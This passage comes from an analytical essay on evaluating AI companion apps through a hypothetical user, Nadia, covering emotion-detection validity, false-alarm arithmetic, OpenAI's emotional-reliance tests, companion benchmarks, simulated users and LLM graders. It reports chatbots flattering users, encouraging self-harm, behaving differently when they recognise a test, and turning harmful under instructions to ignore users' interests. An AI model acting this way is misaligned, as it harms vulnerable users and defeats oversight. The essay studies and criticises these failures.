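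A careful reader can find errors in the paper's printed rules and proof with a pencil, which would be hopeless with the weights of a language model. As printed, the hedonic rules forbid every value of attainability after a state of high or undecided importance. Since every state must have some value of attainability, a person in such a state could never move to another state or even stay where she is. Yet the reported plans include a route from frustration to joy along which importance is high throughout, so the printed rules can't be exactly the ones that produced the plans. The printed proof of the hedonic theorem also depends on these rules, so it doesn't establish anything about the plans.

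This reply is right about mistakes of logic, but weaker about mistakes of fact. Researchers can find out whether "comfort lowers her sense of control" is true of Nadia, or of most people, only by comforting people and observing what happens. An explicit model helps because it makes definite predictions, so a researcher who finds that comfort usually leaves control unchanged knows which line to correct. Brännström and Nieves call for evaluation with real users, without which the model can be corrected only in principle.

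A maker whose app fails a proof can change the assumed effects until the proof succeeds, instead of fixing the app. To guard against this, the maker could publish the model and the evidence for each assumed effect before launch, and date every later change, as it would for the specification. It should also state exactly what it has proved, because "Verified never to cause distress" would mislead nearly every reader if the proof covered four invented feelings and three invented replies.

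Proofs are more dependable for the entries in Nadia's specification that concern only the software. A maker could prove that no conversation continues past the hour she has chosen, or that marketing staff cannot access the records of users in crisis. Such a proof still relies on a model of the software. A verifier can check that model against the program's code and access settings, but has no comparable way to check a model of Nadia's guilt.

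## Measuring what the user feels

A verifier can check a proof about access settings against the program's code. But to check whether comfort lowers Nadia's sense of control, somebody has to find out what she feels, which nobody can observe directly. Her app could infer her feelings from her face, voice, pulse, messages, ratings or answers to questions.

*Construct validity* is the extent to which a score measures what people take it to measure. If a "loneliness score" goes up whenever someone types short sentences, it has low construct validity, even if it is consistent. To test a score's validity, researchers check whether it agrees with other measures of the same thing, whether it stays distinct from measures of different things, and whether it differs between groups that are known to differ.

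A system meant to measure what a user feels can easily measure something else. Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, distinguishes what a speaker feels, what she is trying to convey, and what a listener thinks she feels. For example, a user might be hurt, try to sound amused, and seem angry to a reader. Many systems instead measure only how emotional the words are. In Mohammad's view, machines can never infer a person's true emotional state, but they can sometimes infer enough of it to be useful.

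### Faces and voices

Software that reads faces usually assumes that each emotion has a typical expression, such as a scowl for anger. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence for this assumption and finds it weak. In one analysis of 76 studies that it cites, people made the expected face in only 22% of emotional events on average, and the figure for individual emotions ranged from 11% to 35%. An app that looked for scowls would therefore miss most of a user's anger, and it might mistake concentration for anger. Even when they aren't happy, people can produce the smile that wrinkles the corners of the eyes, which many consider a sign of real happiness.

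Some later results are more favourable. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used 45,231 videos of people's reactions and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish between emotional experiences. In *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships*, the software FaceReader estimated people's arousal and how pleasant their feelings were. Its pleasantness estimates correlated with people's own reports at 0.46 in one group and 0.87 in another, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Its arousal estimates showed no significant correlation in either group.

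Sadness is harder to detect from facial expressions than joy. *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* found that people who reported more joy while watching videos also showed more of it, but found no such relationship for sadness, perhaps because people hardly move their faces when passively watching a screen. People alone with their phones probably don't either. The photographs of facial expressions that researchers have traditionally used are also a poor guide, because actors posed for many of them. In *Faking It Isn't Making It*, viewers judged about a third of the angry, disgusted, frightened and sad faces in standard collections to be unnatural.

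Estimating feelings from voices has a similar problem. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on podcast recordings that listeners had labelled, then compared the models' estimates with what other speakers reported feeling. They scored agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. On unrehearsed monologues, a speech model agreed fairly well with listeners about how calm or excited the speakers sounded (0.48), but hardly at all with the speakers' own reports of how calm or excited they felt (0.03). Models did better on how pleasant the feeling was, and most scored about 0.3 against the speakers' reports.

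The best model reached 0.8 for pleasantness when the subject mattered a great deal to the speaker, which is encouraging for an app that deals with quarrels. However, the same language model had also rated how much each subject mattered, so it may partly have selected the passages that were easiest for it to read.

If the maker trained Nadia's app to make her smile more, the app could learn to tell a joke whenever she mentioned her friend. If the maker trained it to keep her voice calm, it could learn to keep her on dull subjects. In either case, the app's score would improve even though she still hadn't made the call.

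### Bodily signals

Barrett and colleagues found that no bodily or brain measure, alone or in combination, reliably distinguishes one emotion from another. When people are angry, for example, they may sweat more, less or the same amount. The finding also applies to pulse, which seems more objective than a smile because few people can fake it.

Bodily signals are more useful for detecting general strain. *Associations Between Daily Heart Rate Variability and Self-Reported Wellness* followed healthy adults for 14 days and found that variation in the time between heartbeats tracked their reports of stress, fatigue and sleep quality, but not soreness. The paper warns against relying on this measure alone.

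People also move about outside the laboratory, and *Electrocardiogram-Based Mental Stress Detection Amid Everyday Activities Using Machine Learning* reports that mental stress was very hard to tell apart from physical activity, even in working adults under 50. If Nadia's heart is racing, she may be dreading the phone call or may have just climbed the stairs. *A Narrative Review of AI Frameworks for Chronic Stress Detection* adds that age, fitness and sleep affect the same signals, so a program trained on many people's data may learn to distinguish between kinds of people instead of detecting stress. Comparing Nadia only with her own earlier readings would reduce this problem, but it wouldn't separate stress from physical activity.

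Rehearsing a difficult call will probably raise a user's heart rate, so an app whose objective was to lower it would learn to avoid rehearsals and suggest lying down instead.

### Text

Nadia's app works mainly from what she types. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people to label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts, choosing from 28 categories. Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. Their agreement with the writers, corrected for chance, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion, where 1 would be perfect. On a second score, which also has a maximum of 1 and is lowered by both missed and mistaken labels, the models averaged 0.40, readers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer averaged 0.32, and other readers averaged 0.28.

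The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better, but no model can recover a feeling that left no trace in the text. The writers' own labels are also an imperfect standard. Writers chose the emotions they thought each post expressed, sometimes months after writing it, and these may not be what they felt at the time. In customer service chats, *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) found similarly low agreement between participants and outside readers, about 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

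Unlike Nadia's app, the readers in these studies didn't have weeks of conversation with the writer, and they couldn't ask her what she meant. Asking Nadia is better than overriding her account of her feelings, which the metrics for affective sovereignty would also penalise.

Text scores are also easy to raise. If the app's objective was to make Nadia's messages more cheerful, it could ask about her holiday whenever she brought up the quarrel.

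### Why most alarms can be false

Companies also use text to look for users who may be in trouble. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

Suppose a company has a detector that flags 95% of attached users (its *sensitivity*) and correctly passes over 99% of everyone else (its *specificity*). Both figures are invented. If attachment is as common as OpenAI estimated, a million users would divide as follows:

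| | Attached | Not attached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 988,515 | 988,590 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,425 of the 11,410 alarms, about one in eight, are correct. The detector is rarely wrong about any given user, but there are so many unattached users that 1% of them far outnumber all the attached ones. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

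If the company could raise the specificity to 99.9% without losing sensitivity, about 59% of the alarms would be correct, but a stricter detector usually misses more of the people it is meant to find. A second check with the original accuracy would bring the share of correct alarms to 93%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first detector's. They probably wouldn't be if both checks used the same messages. Asking the user would provide new evidence, so an alarm justifies asking Nadia how she is doing, but not locking her account.

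False alarms can also distort a company's estimate of how common a problem is. If 0.05% of users were attached, a detector with 95% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would flag about 0.15% of all users. A company that published the flagged share without correcting it would overstate the problem threefold. OpenAI cautions that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

### Ratings of a reply

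When Nadia gives a reply five stars, we know she liked it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested how far liking a reply can diverge from benefiting from it.

The researchers first tested 11 language models, which on average endorsed what users had done or were planning to do 49% more often than people did. They also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models still endorsed the poster's actions 51% of the time.

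Three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States then tested the effects of such endorsement. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or disapproved. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how the agreeable replies changed the average ratings compared with the disapproving ones.

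| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Participants nevertheless rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted their source more and were more inclined to return to it. Participants who believed that an AI had written the reply trusted it less, but it influenced their judgement of the dispute just as much. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeable ones. Nadia could likewise give five stars to the reply that talked her out of calling her friend.

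The experiments compared agreement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference came from each. The researchers had found that people often took "neutral" replies as agreement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,099 people that did include a neutral chatbot. Participants blamed the other person no more after one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot than after a neutral conversation. So some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may have come from the disapproving replies, although blaming someone else isn't quite the same as believing you were right.

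In the live chats, nobody established who had been in the wrong, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also measured intentions just after the conversation, so they don't show what happened to anyone's relationship. But they are strong evidence that approval can go up while willingness to make peace goes down, and a company that sees only the ratings would have no way to notice.

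### Relief now, effects later

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a paper from Google, make a more general argument about training on such ratings. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train models largely on people's immediate preferences between replies.
2. A user feels comfort and relief during the conversation, so her preferences reflect them.
3. Dependence on the app, or impatience with friends, develops over weeks or months, and the rating of a single reply doesn't reflect it.
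4. Training therefore favours replies that bring relief, whatever their later effects.

They call this narrow focus *alignment myopia*. The argument shows that ratings leave out later effects, which could be good or bad, so researchers have to study those effects separately. It doesn't show that relief is bad for people, and Denton and colleagues cite evidence that companions can improve the long-term wellbeing of people who already have moderate social networks. The paper's claims about society as a whole, such as a weakening of communal grief and solidarity, are much more speculative than its claims about training.

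Diaries and studies that follow people for months can measure how users' lives go later on, but they are expensive to run for millions of users. The results are also hard to attribute to the model. If a user is happier a year later, the cause could be the app, a new job or the passage of time. By the time researchers have their results, the developer will often have replaced the model.

Many companies that recommend videos and posts moved from counting clicks to estimating "long-term value". Denton and colleagues observe that these companies mostly measured it by whether people kept coming back, which dependent users also do.

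### Questionnaires and changing standards

Unlike a rating of a reply, a questionnaire can cover the rest of Nadia's life. But Barrett and colleagues point out that self-reports require people to put their feelings into words, which some can't do, and that people can be in an emotional state without being aware of it. Even so, scientists who study facial movements compare them with self-reports more often than with any other measure of emotion.

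The meaning of an answer can also change over time if people change the standard by which they rate themselves, which is called a *response shift*. Suppose Nadia rates her satisfaction with her friends at 6 out of 10 in January and 5 in April. Her friendships may have gotten worse, or they may be unchanged but her friends seem less understanding compared with an app that always agrees with her. Her standard could also fall. After three months of seeing nobody, she might give an 8 to a dull evening with a colleague.

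Ibrahim and colleagues found a possible response shift in a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, in which the chatbot groups discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day. Users of a sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than users of a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent about as much time with other people. They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. This gap was narrower than among users of the neutral chatbot, which statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

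The difference is small, and the experiment didn't directly test for a response shift. Participants' conversations with friends might instead have become worse in some way the researchers didn't measure. Even a response shift wouldn't make the finding harmless. If Nadia now enjoys her friends less because her standard has risen, a hedonist would still count that as a loss.

To check for a response shift, a verifier could ask Nadia in April to rate January again by her present standard. If she now gives it a 4, her friendships have improved from 4 to 5 in her current view, even though her original scores fell from 6 to 5. This method relies on her memory, which the app may have influenced. He could also ask her to rate the same description of an invented person's friendships in both months. If her rating falls from 7 to 5, her standard has changed. Her answers to factual questions, such as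 how many friends she saw last week, depend less on her standard.

*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire that measures whether people think an AI system acts on their values. The researchers used expert ratings and statistical tests to reduce 1,429 items from earlier questionnaires to 13 statements, which users rate from 1 to 5. Eight concern *value understanding*, such as whether the system "can put itself in my shoes". The other five concern *value manifestation*, or whether the system's actions reflect what the user wants. These five are worded negatively (for example, "led me away from what I wanted"), so the researchers reverse their scores. The overall score is the average of the two parts. If a user's scores average 4.5 for understanding and 2.5 for manifestation, the overall score is 3.5. The system's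 maker learns more from the two separate scores, because they show that the user feels understood but isn't getting what she wants.

The scale passed several tests of validity. People gave higher scores to a self-driving car that turned carefully than to one that took a risk, and to a travel assistant that planned a trip to London in England than to one that picked London, Ontario. Scores were only weakly related to how much people liked technology. But participants watched or read about these systems instead of using them, and neither comparison involved flattery. Both parts of the scale correlated with trust at about 0.6. Agreeable replies increased trust in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, so they would probably increase these scores too. Nadia could also give the highest score to an app that had changed her values and then acted faithfully on the new ones.

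Hegemann and colleagues suggest testing the scale as a training signal, with either users or a model acting for them giving the answers. They warn that a system trained this way "may learn to appear understanding rather than to understand". They recommend combining the scale with measures of behaviour that don't depend on the user's impression, and rechecking the scale's validity once developers have trained systems on it. One statement on the scale is about whether the user and the system have similar identities, so a companion app could raise its score by inventing a childhood like Nadia's.

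### Short reports during the day

A verifier could send a few short questions to Nadia's phone several times a day, instead of asking her in April about the past three months. Researchers call this *ecological momentary assessment*. It relies less on memory, and it can show what tends to come before a change of mood. In *Predicting experiences of paranoia and auditory verbal hallucinations in daily life*, for example, participants wore a wrist sensor and a chest belt, and the researchers matched each report with readings from the 20 minutes before it. A verifier could similarly find out whether Nadia feels better after using the app or after seeing a friend.

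These reports can mislead if people skip them. Suppose Nadia gets six prompts in a day. She answers the four that arrive while she is alone, when her mood averages 4 out of 10, and ignores the two that arrive while she is out with friends, when her mood is 8. Her recorded average is 4, but her true average is 5.3. An app that kept her at home would lose fewer of her answers, so comparing her with a busier user would be unfair.

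The verifier should ask the user how she feels at random times, chosen without involving the app. If the app chose when to ask, it could learn to ask just after comforting her. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people consistently felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than others did after talking to the neutral one, so reports from the end of each session would have made the sycophantic chatbot look like the better product. The verifier should also publish how many prompts went unanswered.

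### The cost to privacy

Measuring Nadia's feelings better usually means collecting more information about her. A camera would record her face, a chest belt her heartbeat, and a diary the evenings she spent alone. Some of the information would be about her friend, who never agreed to take part. Mohammad asks whether it is ethical to determine something as private as a person's mental state at all, and warns that a system that recognises only some ways of expressing emotion makes other ways seem abnormal.

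Asking people about their feelings is less intrusive than inferring them. Nadia can skip a question or lie, but she can't control what someone can infer from her pulse. A verifier currently loses fairly little by leaving out cameras and heart monitors, because they are poor at identifying particular emotions. If they become more accurate, both the verifier's reason to use them and Nadia's reason to refuse will be stronger.

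A maker can also measure fewer people. To estimate what share of users see their friends at least weekly, 400 randomly chosen users are enough for a margin of error of about five percentage points, if most of them answer. But if 0.15% of users are attached, a sample of 400 will probably include none of them, and the maker would need about 100,000 people to expect 150. Scanning everyone's messages would find more attached users, but the invented detector would raise seven false alarms for every correct one. If staff reviewed each alarm, they would read the intimate conversations of seven unattached users for every attached user they found.

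It therefore seems reasonable to test whether the app helps on small samples of consenting users, and to scan everyone only for dangers such as suicide, where missing one person could lead to a death. For attachment, the app could offer Nadia a short questionnaire that stays on her phone and shows the result only to her. The maker would learn nothing from it, and the most attached users might never open it, but it would keep her loneliness private.

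## Testing how the system behaves

A maker can learn a good deal about how its app behaves while leaving Nadia's loneliness private. Another person or a program plays a lonely user, and the maker checks the app's replies. Such tests are cheap enough to run before every release. AI companies publish many of the results in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models.

### How to build a behaviour test

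Under Nadia's specification, the app must not raise a new subject when she says goodbye. To test this, a verifier first writes scenarios, such as 300 evenings on which a worried user says she is going to bed. He then defines good and bad replies precisely enough for two readers to reach the same verdict. This is difficult because a kind reply, such as "Sleep well, and tell me tomorrow how the call went," can also give the user a reason to come back.

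Next he generates the conversations, with a person or a language model playing the user. Clinicians, other trained readers or another model grade the app's replies, and he reports the *pass rate*, the share of replies that met the definition. De Freitas and colleagues followed much the same steps in their farewell study.

Even if the app passes all 300 conversations, its true failure rate in such conversations could be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The pass rate also depends on whether the verifier counts replies or conversations. Suppose that 100 conversations contain ten replies each and that 50 of the 1,000 replies are bad, so the app passes on 95% of its replies. The share of conversations with no bad replies is only 50% if the bad replies fall in 50 different conversations, but 95% if they make up all the replies in five conversations.

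### OpenAI's test for emotional reliance

*Emotional reliance* is dependence on a system for emotional support at the expense of the user's other relationships or activities. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model at the time, had raised compliance on OpenAI's test for emotional reliance from 50% to 97%.

The company's guide to the behaviour separates healthy engagement from signs of exclusive attachment "at the expense of real-world relationships, their well-being, or obligations". Similarly, under Sharma and colleagues' rubric, a user who calls the AI a friend or talks to it at great length isn't dependent if she still functions independently and has other support. Both definitions depend on the user's life outside the conversation, which a grader knows about only if the user mentions it.

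More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with the work. Some wrote ideal replies or analysed the model's replies, while others rated replies from different models or advised on the general approach. In OpenAI's example of a good reply, someone says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model thanks them, then explains that it is there to add to, not replace, the good things people give them.

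The 97% figure comes from a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, graded by language models rather than the clinicians. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the exact scores as 0.507 and 0.976. It calls the measure "not_unsafe", meaning that the output contains nothing that OpenAI's policy disallows, so a dull or useless reply could pass.

OpenAI built the test around cases in which its existing models did not yet give ideal replies. This makes the test sensitive, but it can also exaggerate progress. Suppose two equally good models each mishandle 1,000 of 10,000 conversations, 400 of them the same. On a test of the older model's 1,000 failures, the older model scores 0% and the newer one 60%. The real test was less extreme, since the earlier GPT-5 passed half of it. OpenAI also estimates that non-compliant replies fell by about 80% in actual ChatGPT traffic, so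 much of the improvement was probably real. But the company used the same guide to teach the model and to decide what counted as improvement.

Clinicians also compared some replies themselves, and in a sample of 507 on emotional reliance, they found 42% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. On the automated test, undesired answers fell by 95%, but compared with a different earlier model. The clinicians' figure is a relative reduction, so if half of GPT-4o's answers had been undesired, 29% of the new GPT-5's answers would still be undesired.

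Experts who scored the same reply agreed on whether it was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, across emotional reliance, suicide and other mental health subjects. For roughly one reply in four, then, the verdict depends on which clinician the company asks. Some of the agreement is due to chance, since two clinicians who each rejected half of the replies at random would agree half the time. By that standard, the midpoint of the range, 74%, is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

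### OpenAI's results from 2026

A fixed conversation can't show how a user would react to what the model has just written. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced tests that simulate extended conversations. OpenAI's August system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports results from such tests. A simulated user responds to the model and tries to draw out bad replies. The grader checks every reply, whereas OpenAI's standard tests check only the last one.

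| Share of replies that complied | GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance, simulated conversations | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 96.7% | 90.1% |

Of these two falls, only the one for self-harm was statistically significant. If the measured rates are accurate, though, the new model broke the policy on emotional reliance about three and a half times as often as the old one (3.9% of replies against 1.1%). On a separate test of emotional reliance with users under 18, the new model scored 92.1% and the old one 93.7%, which was also not a significant difference.

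OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on every safety test, and better on emotional reliance among users under 18. OpenAI cautions against comparing scores from different cards because it keeps changing its policies, conversations and graders. The 97% from 2025 and the 96% from 2026 are therefore not evidence of a slight decline.

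### Public benchmarks

OpenAI runs these tests on its own models and judges them by its own policies. Outside researchers have built public benchmarks that apply one standard to models from several developers. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) grades single replies to users who seek companionship. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) and *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) grade whole conversations. HumaneBench, built by the Silicon Valley collective Building Humane Technology, tests whether a model still protects users when its instructions change (Digital Watch, *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being*).

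| Benchmark | What it scores | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTIMA, August 2025 | Whether a reply reinforces companionship or maintains boundaries | 368 prompts, 4 models | Reinforcing replies were more common in every model |
| HumaneBench, November 2025 | Eight principles, including respect for users' attention | 800 prompts, 15 models | Ten models turned harmful when told to ignore human interests |
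| CompanionBench, August 2026 | Ten skills of emotional support, and whether the user opens up | 500 pairs of Chinese and English personas, 28 systems | Systems often offered warmth in place of real support |
| ImpactBench, October 2026 | 809 good or harmful behaviours, taken from 26 benchmarks | 48,540 conversations, 10 models | Models showed the good behaviour in 68.7% of tests and avoided the harmful one in 53.1% |

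The benchmarks differ on what counts as a good reply. To write INTIMA's prompts, Kaffee and colleagues picked 53 detailed Reddit posts about AI companions and sorted what users described into 32 behaviours, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people. Three language models wrote prompts for each behaviour, and the researchers kept 31 of the behaviours. They count offers of constant availability and follow-up questions that prolong the chat as reinforcing companionship. But OpenAI's example of a good reply includes the line "I can be here anytime" and ends with a question about what makes talking to the model easier. INTIMA's graders might well mark it as both reinforcing companionship and maintaining boundaries.

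HumaneBench is the most relevant of the four to companies that rent a model and write their own instructions for it, as the maker of Nadia's app may do. Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being* explains that the team tested each model under three conditions. Many models improved when told to put humane principles first. When told to disregard people's interests, only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 kept behaving well, according to ForkLog. If the maker of Nadia's app has told the model to keep her talking, she can therefore learn little about the app from the model's good score under ordinary instructions.

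ImpactBench has the most recent results for several developers. On its psychological measures, GPT-5.6 Terra avoided the harmful behaviour in 58.7% of tests, Grok 4.6 in 56.4%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 54.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash in 41.0% and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 23.6%. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also converted 25 measures from HumaneBench into conversations of six turns, each made up of one user message and one reply. In this format, models avoided the harmful behaviours in only 34.0% of tests.

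In the part of ImpactBench on emotional dependence, the ten models avoided harmful behaviour in 35.0% of conversations. They refrained from inviting the user to continue or come back in only 1.7%, or one conversation in 60. Yet they scored 93.3% on coaching users to set protective boundaries and confide in people they trust. A single reply to Nadia could both direct her to someone she trusts and invite her back, by encouraging her to call her friend and then asking her to return and report on the call.

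Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score for avoiding dependence, 59.7%, so GPT-5.6 Luna must have scored no higher. In OpenAI's August card, however, 96.5% of Luna's replies complied with the policy on emotional reliance. Part of the gap arises because the first test scores whole conversations and the card scores single replies. If each of six replies independently has a 96.5% chance of passing, about 81% of conversations will contain no failure. The rest of the gap presumably comes from different scenarios and standards, and the two teams may also have tested different versions of Luna. A company that could choose between the tests could truthfully report 96.5% instead of a score below 60%.

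### Users who don't exist

In most of these tests, a language model plays the user. ImpactBench used Claude Sonnet 5 for this role. Ten of the project's own experts rated 86 of the conversations and judged the simulated user somewhat or very realistic in 81% of them. They also judged that it put significant or extreme pressure on the tested model in 71%. It did so because the researchers had told it to persist and to change tactics when deflected.

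Pressure is useful for finding failures, but Nadia may not apply any. She could agree each time the app gently suggests calling her friend, thank it, and keep chatting until two in the morning. A test full of pushy users would be a poor guide to how the app behaves with her. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn against reading their failure rates as estimates of how often models fail in ordinary use. Claude Sonnet 5 was also one of the ten models they tested, so in a tenth of the conversations the simulated user and the system being tested were the same model.

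Liu, Chai and colleagues tried to make simulated users more lifelike by training their simulator on hundreds of thousands of messages from real users. The simulated users hide their deeper worries until the system earns their trust. In one example, a woman due to marry next year admits that she is terrified of marriage. She says more if the reply recognises that she fears handing over control of her life, but withdraws if it warmly assures her that everyone feels this way and that she will be happy.

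This is a good test of whether a system notices what the woman is afraid of. But real users seldom confided deeply after a good reply (about 2% of messages), so the researchers had to take such moments, and many of the withdrawals, from artificial conversations. The simulated user opens up when psychological theory predicts a person would. If real people also confide in a chatbot that flatters them, as seems likely from experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the simulator wouldn't show it.

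*AttuneBench* (2026) reports a different approach, in which real participants talk to a model and annotate each turn. The researchers then compare other models' readings of the conversation with the participants' own. The emotions are real, but the participants were reacting to the first model, so their annotations can't show how the conversation would have gone after a different reply.

Results from simulated and real users can also conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol got worse on self-harm in simulated conversations, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies during online experiments and released the model while promising to investigate. Perhaps the simulation was unrealistic, or the online monitoring missed rare cases. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. ImpactBench's developers tried to prevent this but couldn't rule it out.

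### Graders with the same faults

GPT-5.6 Luna graded all of ImpactBench's conversations, including its own. Luna came second overall, just behind another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra. That ranking could reflect favouritism, or the two models may have behaved best. Where several outside experts had graded the same conversations, Luna agreed with the majority 83.3% of the time, but an average over all models can't show whether it graded OpenAI's models more leniently. When the researchers had Luna grade 240 conversations three times each, it gave the same verdict every time for only 82.5% of them.

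Using a panel of judges helps with some of this. *INTIMA* originally used one judge and one sample per prompt, according to *Beyond Small Talk* (2026), which used three judges. Liu, Chai and colleagues used judges from three model families and excluded any judge from the same family as the system under test.

Excluding judges creates a new problem if some are stricter than others. Suppose judge A would give a reply 5 out of 10 and judges B and C would each give it 7. A system from A's family is not scored by A, so it averages 7, while an equally good system from an unrelated company averages 6.3. The researchers corrected for this with a statistical model that estimates each judge's strictness separately from each system's quality.

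The correction can't remove a fault that every judge shares. If training on human approval has made all three models favor flattery, their judgments will agree and the ranking will look reliable. Sharma and colleagues found a similar weakness in a reward model. Human graders are a partial check on this if they know more than what pleased the user.

### Harm that builds up

A grader who sees one reply at a time can miss a pattern. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examined 114 real conversations on Character.AI and Replika, excluding roleplay. Users showed some behaviour relevant to overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of their messages, so someone who read one random message from each conversation would usually have missed it. These behaviours aren't harms in themselves, and the study found relational harm much less often.

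The last reply can also mislead evaluators. In one ImpactBench conversation, a user was weighing a job offer in another city. GPT-5.6 Terra first laid out the considerations, but responded to the user's impatience by writing "Turn down this offer." When challenged, it said it had been too certain and returned to the trade-offs. Someone who graded only the ending would have passed the model, although a real user might already have written to the employer.

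Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied much longer histories from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families had. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, not 391,000 conversations, as Ifländer and colleagues write. Many of the participants came from a support group, and one died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions.

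The team drew up 28 codes, such as a user's suicidal thoughts or a chatbot's claim to be sentient, and had a Gemini model apply them to every message. All 19 users had treated the chatbot as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already more absorbed may have been more likely to turn romantic.

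The sycophancy figure of over 70% that Ifländer and colleagues cite also comes from these logs. Moore and colleagues give more than 80% in their introduction. Their broad definition of sycophancy includes showing understanding by summarising what the user has said, which good counsellors also do and which made up 36% of the chatbots' messages. Moore and colleagues had no comparison group of unharmed users, so neither figure is evidence that sycophancy was more common in these logs than elsewhere.

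Results for people in crisis are more alarming but rest on few messages. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56% of these, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10%. The paper reports in one place that chatbots encouraged violence after a third of the 82 messages about it, and in another that they did so after 17%. For both subjects, two researchers had checked every message that the model flagged. They rejected 51 of its 133 flags for violence, which shows how unreliable an unchecked grader can be. Across all codes, the model matched the human majority in 77.9% of a sample.

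The logs are most useful for showing how much current tests leave out. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, about as many as an ImpactBench conversation, but the average was 82, so a minority must have been much longer. Some users exchanged tens of thousands of messages over a few months, a history that a test of six or even twenty turns doesn't cover.

A test of single replies would have caught many of the chatbots' messages, such as their declarations of love. It would be much harder to catch an app that comforted Nadia every evening for a year, if every reply was sympathetic and sensibly suggested that she see her friends. A verifier would have to assess the whole year of conversations and know whether she had seen her friends.

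### From a compliant reply to a better life

Suppose that Nadia's app passes 97% of its tests. Its maker would like to conclude that she is better off with it than with the written guide named in its specification. That conclusion needs four things to be true:

1. The app's replies followed the policy in the test.
2. The grader read the policy as careful clinicians would.
3. The app behaves the same way with real users, over months, with its own instructions and memory.
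4. People who receive such replies end up better off than people who get the guide.

A behaviour test can establish the first, human graders can check the second, and logs from users who agree to share them can help with the third. The inference fails at the fourth, however many conversations are simulated, because a simulated Nadia has no friend to lose or win back. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that their own benchmark measures behaviour that may stand in for an effect on people, but not the effect itself.

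Behavior that complies with a developer's policy may not benefit the user. Telling a lonely man that he deserves human company complies with OpenAI's policy, and it may prompt him to ring his brother. But if he has no brother and has heard the same advice from everyone else, he may feel rejected. Similar assumptions have failed in medicine. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign, until a large trial found that some of the drugs increased deaths.

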